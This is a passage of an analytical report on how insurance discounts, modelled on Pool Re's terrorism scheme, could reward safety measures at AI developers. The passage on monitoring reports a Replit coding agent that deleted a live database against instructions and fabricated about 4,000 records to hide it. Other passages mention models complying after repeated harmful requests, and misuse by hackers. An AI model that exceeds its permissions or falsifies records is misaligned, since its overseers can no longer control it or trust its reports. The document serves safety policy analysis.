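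In a 2025 article on when insurance reduces harm, Trout found a similar limit in older kinds of insurance. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses.

Insurance for AI developers would probably also have a government guarantee, and Pool Re's experience helps to show who should pay for a discount. The Treasury bore most of the cost of Pool Re's credit but had little to gain from lower claims. A government that guaranteed AI losses would have a better reason to pay. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the US alone at over $10tn. If someone used AI to cause an epidemic that did that much harm, and private insurance paid the first $20bn, insurers would bear 0.2% of the cost, so almost all the benefit of preventing the epidemic would go to the public.

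Pool Re's way of deciding when cover applies would be harder to copy. Pool Re's *Scheme Guide* (2024) excludes losses from bomb hoaxes, because the Treasury cannot certify an act that never took place. The Treasury can tell whether a bomb went off, but after an AI disaster, a government might have to decide whether a model caused the harm and, if a criminal had used several, whose model it was.

Pool Re's experience may be a poor guide here because official guidance for AI is newer and vaguer than the guidance for physical security. VSAT scored companies against established advice on such things as barriers and evacuation plans. The US government's AI risk framework only recommends safeguards, and ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucination, the tendency of models to present invented facts as true. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI standard must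 either change as fast as the technology or stay abstract. They also prefer standards that measure results, which for a car would mean testing how quickly it stops rather than checking that it has brakes. A multiple-choice questionnaire like VSAT can do little more than check whether safeguards are in place.

### Where a developer differs from a landlord

Pool Re had thousands of potential applicants for its credit, while an AI insurer might have only five. On the earlier assumptions, inspecting a Pool Re policyholder paid for itself only if the premium was above about £83,000. An AI developer might pay tens of millions of dollars a year, so its insurer could easily afford inspections, and Pool Re's reliance on self-assessment would be a poor guide. Insurance staff told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m already get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

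A small membership would also cause trouble that Pool Re never had. If five developers each paid $40m a year and the insurer recovered the cost of any discount from the other members, a $4m credit for one developer would add $1m to the bill of each of the other four. Pool Re's credits probably cost it well under 2% of its premium income, so no member had much reason to object to them. Five competing AI companies would object, and each would have a motive to dispute its rivals' scores. VSAT's promise of confidentiality would also be hard to keep in such a small group.

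Pool Re's experience provides no evidence about liability, which matters more to an AI developer than anything else in its insurance. A landlord buys terrorism cover because a bomb would destroy the landlord's own property. Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, and a developer wants cover only for the part that a court would make it pay. If a safety measure would prevent an average of $10m of harm a year, but the developer expects to be liable for only 30% of it, the measure is worth $3m a year to the developer. Making developers liable whether or not they were negligent could raise that figure towards $10m, a bigger change than most discounts would make.

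Liability also has less effect on a company that could not pay. Trout considered a developer that suddenly owed $20bn, roughly the most any company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, but many start-ups could not. Trout had earlier thought this inability to pay was the main reason for carelessness, but concluded that competition for market share mattered more. A start-up's managers are more likely to worry about falling behind rivals than about a rare lawsuit.

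Pool Re's experience is only partly relevant to AI developers, because they make the product that might cause the harm, whereas landlords don't make bombs. Barriers at one building may send an attacker to the next, but a developer that stops its model from making dangerous mistakes removes that danger altogether. Deliberate misuse is closer to terrorism, because a criminal whom one company's model refuses to help can try another company's, or download a model and run it privately. A discount for blocking misuse could therefore have the same weakness as a discount for barriers, since the attacker may go elsewhere.

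The three-year life of a VSAT certificate would be too long for AI developers. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, a developer whose agents could work alone for an hour when inspectors examined them would have agents that could work alone for eight hours after one year and for about three weeks after three years.

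Pool Re would also be a misleading guide to demand among AI developers. Its cover extends ordinary property insurance, which most businesses buy anyway, and its scheme guide bars members from selling terrorism cover on property they do not also insure against other risks. Developers have no equivalent policy to which insurers could add catastrophe cover, and the largest could insure themselves. A 10% discount gives no benefit to a developer that does not buy the insurance, so any discount would probably need a legal requirement to buy cover. Trout suggests limits of about $2bn or more for a few leading developers, with no exclusions for attacks on critical infrastructure or for biological and other mass-casualty weapons.

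### A specimen credit

The following credit is an invented example. It would apply to a compulsory catastrophe policy, last one year, and be worth up to 10% of the premium, like Pool Re's.

| Measure | Discount | Evidence | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 3% | Outside experts try to steal a dummy model, and inspectors check who can reach the real one | Every six months |
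| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 3% | Outside testers with full access report before release | Every major model, then every quarter |
| Incident reporting | 2% | An auditor compares the developer's reports with customers' complaints and a sample of logs | Every year |
| Monitoring of deployed systems | 2% | Inspectors stage misuse and count how much of it the developer notices | Every quarter |

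Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a serious failure in weight security would cancel the whole credit. Otherwise, a developer would earn each part of the credit separately, with no overall pass mark like VSAT's.

Inspectors would visit twice, with time between the visits for the developer to fix problems found on the first. Trout and colleagues recommend this for businesses that use AI, and VSAT similarly let companies retake the questions.

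The developer would have to repeat the capability tests and the staged misuse before making any major change to a model. Otherwise it would lose those two parts of the credit from the day of the change. Four kinds of change would count:

- releasing a newly trained model
- training an existing model further, if its dangerous capabilities rise by more than a set amount
- giving a model new powers, such as spending money or running software without supervision
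- removing a safeguard

Publishing a model's weights would end the credit for protecting them, since nobody can take them back.

Suppose a developer pays a $40m premium and releases a new model five months into the year without testing it. The two parts of the credit it loses are worth $2m a year, so losing them for the remaining seven months costs about $1.2m. That would hardly deter a company in a hurry to release. The insurer would do better to refuse to cover the new model until the tests were complete, and to give the credit only for work beyond that minimum.

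### How well an insurer could check each measure

Protecting model weights from theft is the measure closest to Pool Re's own work. *Terrorism Threat to Data Centres* (2026), published by Pool Re, warns of a realistic possibility that terrorists could want to attack UK data centres. Pool Re expects that any attack now would probably be carried out by one person or a small group using simple means such as fire or a vehicle. A fence that protects the building from a lorry would not stop someone copying a model's weights over a network.

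Inspectors can easily check who has access to the weights and whether the company keeps proper records. It is harder to know whether the defences would stop an expert thief, and the answer can change quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, so a developer that had passed a break-in test in March would have needed another by May. Trout and colleagues quote the head of the US National Security Agency as saying the model had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

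Several outside bodies can already test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They include the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and the research groups METR and Apollo Research. An auditor can easily confirm whether a test took place and whether it came before release. Trout cites reports that leading companies had rushed these tests or run them only after releasing a model, so the date matters.

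It is much harder to tell whether a test was good enough. Trout and colleagues note that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and agree by the tenth attempt, so a short test can make it look safer than it is. They add that thorough testing depends on how much access the developer allows, and they want insurers to charge noticeably less for deeper access. The discount should reward the quality of the test and the developer's response to the results. If it rewarded a low danger score, developers would gain by choosing weak testers, and if it rewarded testing alone, a developer could earn it for a dangerous model with no safeguards.

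An auditor cannot tell from a blank incident report whether a company had no incidents or didn't report them, but comparing two sources can give an estimate of the total. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and an auditor working separately from customers' complaints finds 20, of which ten are on the developer's list. Since the developer caught half of the auditor's incidents, it probably caught about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 80. This assumes that each list was equally likely to include every incident. Customers tend to complain about the failures that developers also notice, so the true total could well be higher.

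Reporting also exposes a company to lawsuits, so its lawyers may prefer to keep incidents quiet. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation. A project that pooled malpractice claims against American anaesthetists produced new safety measures, and premiums fell. A credit should never depend on how few incidents a developer reports, because that would further discourage reporting.

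Monitoring leaves records that an insurer could check at little cost. A company that sells access to a model already knows which version each customer uses, whether the content filter is on, how often it blocks requests and what tools the model calls. But an insurer cannot see misuse that the developer missed. In November 2025 Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Monitoring worked in that case, but the case does not show how many others went undetected.

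Staged misuse would provide some of the missing evidence. If inspectors made 50 hidden attempts and the developer noticed 45, the insurer would have a detection rate of 90% for attacks of that kind. The developer should also keep its logs where the model cannot change them. A coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to stop making changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

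The shortage of reliable inspectors affects all four measures. By some estimates more than 500 firms in the UK sell checks on AI systems, but Trout and colleagues think few if any have certificates from the national accreditation service. An insurer would probably have to train its own staff or borrow engineers from developers.

### What a 10% discount would buy

Wharram is an invented AI developer, and all its figures are invented except the rate it pays for insurance. It must carry $500m of catastrophe cover. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 8%, Wharram pays $40m a year. That rate is about 700 times the average Pool Re charged in the last year of its tariff, so the full specimen credit of 10% is worth much more here, saving Wharram $4m a year.

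Meeting all four parts of the credit would cost Wharram $6m a year more than it now spends on safety. It would gain $3m in other ways, for example by finding faults before customers do, leaving a net cost of $3m. A 10% discount on its $40m premium would save it $4m, so Wharram would come out $1m ahead. It would still come out ahead with any discount above 7.5% on the same premium, or with a 10% discount on any premium above $30m.

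The tests might also delay a release. Suppose each week of delay costs Wharram $15m in lost profit, and the tests take two weeks longer than Wharram's own. The remaining cost rises to $33m. To cover that, the insurer would have to take 82.5% off the $40m premium. A 10% discount would cover it only if the premium were $330m, two-thirds of the amount insured, which no company would pay.

The longest delay a discount can pay for is:

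weeks = (discount + other benefits − cost of the measures) ÷ cost of a week's delay

The table applies this to larger premiums and discounts. The 40% discount is roughly the largest difference in premiums that nuclear insurers make between plants. The $1bn charge comes from the earlier example of a developer that pays for all the harm it might cause, including harm that no private insurer would cover.

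| Annual charge | Discount | Saving | Longest delay it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m for $500m of cover | 10% | $4m | 11 hours |
| $40m for $500m of cover | 40% | $16m | 6 days |
| $160m for $2bn of cover | 10% | $16m | 6 days |
| $160m for $2bn of cover | 40% | $64m | 4 weeks |
| $1bn for all expected harm | 10% | $100m | 6½ weeks |

The rows for $2bn of cover are optimistic, since Trout expects private insurers to stop offering cover much past $500m. The assumed cost of delay may also be too low for the largest developers. OpenAI projected revenue of $13bn for 2025, or $250m a week. If a week's delay cost a fifth of that, a $64m saving would pay for about nine days. A company that released three major models a year would have to spread the same saving over three delays.

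A modest discount could therefore encourage measures that do not delay a release, such as better weight security, incident reporting and monitoring, but it would be a poor way to persuade a developer to test for longer before release. Making longer testing a condition of cover for every leading developer would work better, partly because each developer would lose less money by waiting. If half of Wharram's $15m weekly loss came from customers who left for a rival's newer model, a rule that also delayed the rivals might avoid much of that half.

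### Three ways to reward safety

Since 2015 Pool Re has tried a fixed discount, then larger retained losses, then a graded report for insurers. An AI insurer could use any of them.

With a set discount, Wharram's finance director would know before spending anything that a full score would earn a $4m discount, and no underwriter could later decide to ignore the work. There are so few developers that the insurer could check whether each one had taken the measures it claimed. Smaller companies could also learn what insurers expect from a published list of measures.

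But somebody has to choose the size of the discount, and Pool Re never showed that its own percentage was right. The choice is harder for AI because much of a developer's premium pays investors for taking on uncertainty. The catastrophe-bond proposal assumed that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. On $500m of cover that is $10m, a quarter of Wharram's premium. To justify a $4m discount from lower claims alone, the four measures would have to cut expected losses by 40%. They might also make the risk less uncertain, which would justify part of the discount, but nobody has measured either effect. A set discount would also go out of date, and once Wharram had full marks, the discount would give it no reason to improve further.

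With a graded report, inspectors would grade each developer and insurers would decide how much the grade should affect the premium, as Pool Re let them do with TERRA, so nobody would have to fix a percentage in advance. American property insurers already use grades this way. The Insurance Services Office scores a town's fire protection from 0 to 105.5, based on factors such as water supply and fire crews' training, and insurers charge less where the score is better.

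Nuclear insurance is closer to the AI case, because it also has few customers and few accidents. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. According to Trout, their ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. This suggests that the insurer is measuring something real, though it does not prove that better-rated plants have fewer accidents.

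An AI developer's grade could also be useful outside insurance. Trout and colleagues describe proposals for governments to license independent bodies to test AI products, and for courts to presume that the maker of a product that passes has taken proper care. That protection might be worth more to a developer than a lower premium. If the test was weak, though, the presumption could harm victims by making it harder for them to win compensation.

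If insurers are left to decide how to use the grades, they may ignore them. Fire insurers can learn what a score means from thousands of towns and many fires. An AI insurer with five customers would have to rely on judgement, and underwriters' judgement of AI does not yet look reliable. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported having mature controls over AI agents. Those businesses use AI rather than develop it, but developers should be harder to assess. A developer would also hide a bad grade if it could, so the scheme would have to send every grade straight to the insurer.

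The insurer would have a financial reason to use the grade if it bore more of the losses itself. Suppose Wharram and four other developers form a mutual that bears the first $2bn of any loss. Wharram has a one in 100 chance each year of causing a $2bn loss, and the four measures would halve that chance, saving the mutual an average of $10m a year. Wharram's own share of the saving is $2m, less than the $3m the measures would cost it after other benefits, so it would not adopt them on its own initiative. The other four members would save $8m between them, so they would have good reason to insist that Wharram adopt the measures.

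Environmental insurance provides some support for this design. In the studies that Trout reviewed, insurance seemed to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse. Trout's explanation is that insurers work hard to prevent losses that could ruin them. Cyber insurance provides similar evidence. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware spread, the gap between the best and worst insurers' claims as a share of premiums widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better underwriting and loss prevention, though the best insurers may simply have chosen safer customers.

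The mutual would have no financial interest in preventing losses above its $2bn limit. If the measures delayed Wharram's release by two weeks, they would cost $33m and save the mutual $10m, so it would have no financial reason to demand them. The delay might still be well worth it to the public, which would bear any loss above the limit. Raising the limit would give the mutual more reason to demand such measures, but insurers and developers would have to hold more capital, and smaller developers might be unable to join.

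The other members would also be Wharram's competitors. They could use inspections to slow it down, or agree to inspect one another leniently. Trout sees another problem if developers are liable only when they are negligent. Courts tend to judge care by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry has an incentive to keep standards low, because this can keep claims down. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

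A scheme built on retained losses would also have to stop the insurer from passing its share of the risk to others. Pool Re lets members reinsure their retentions elsewhere, but when a member reinsures another insurer, the scheme guide requires that insurer to keep a "significant proportion" of the risk. An AI scheme could apply the same rule to the mutual, so that it had enough of its own money at stake to justify paying for proper inspections.
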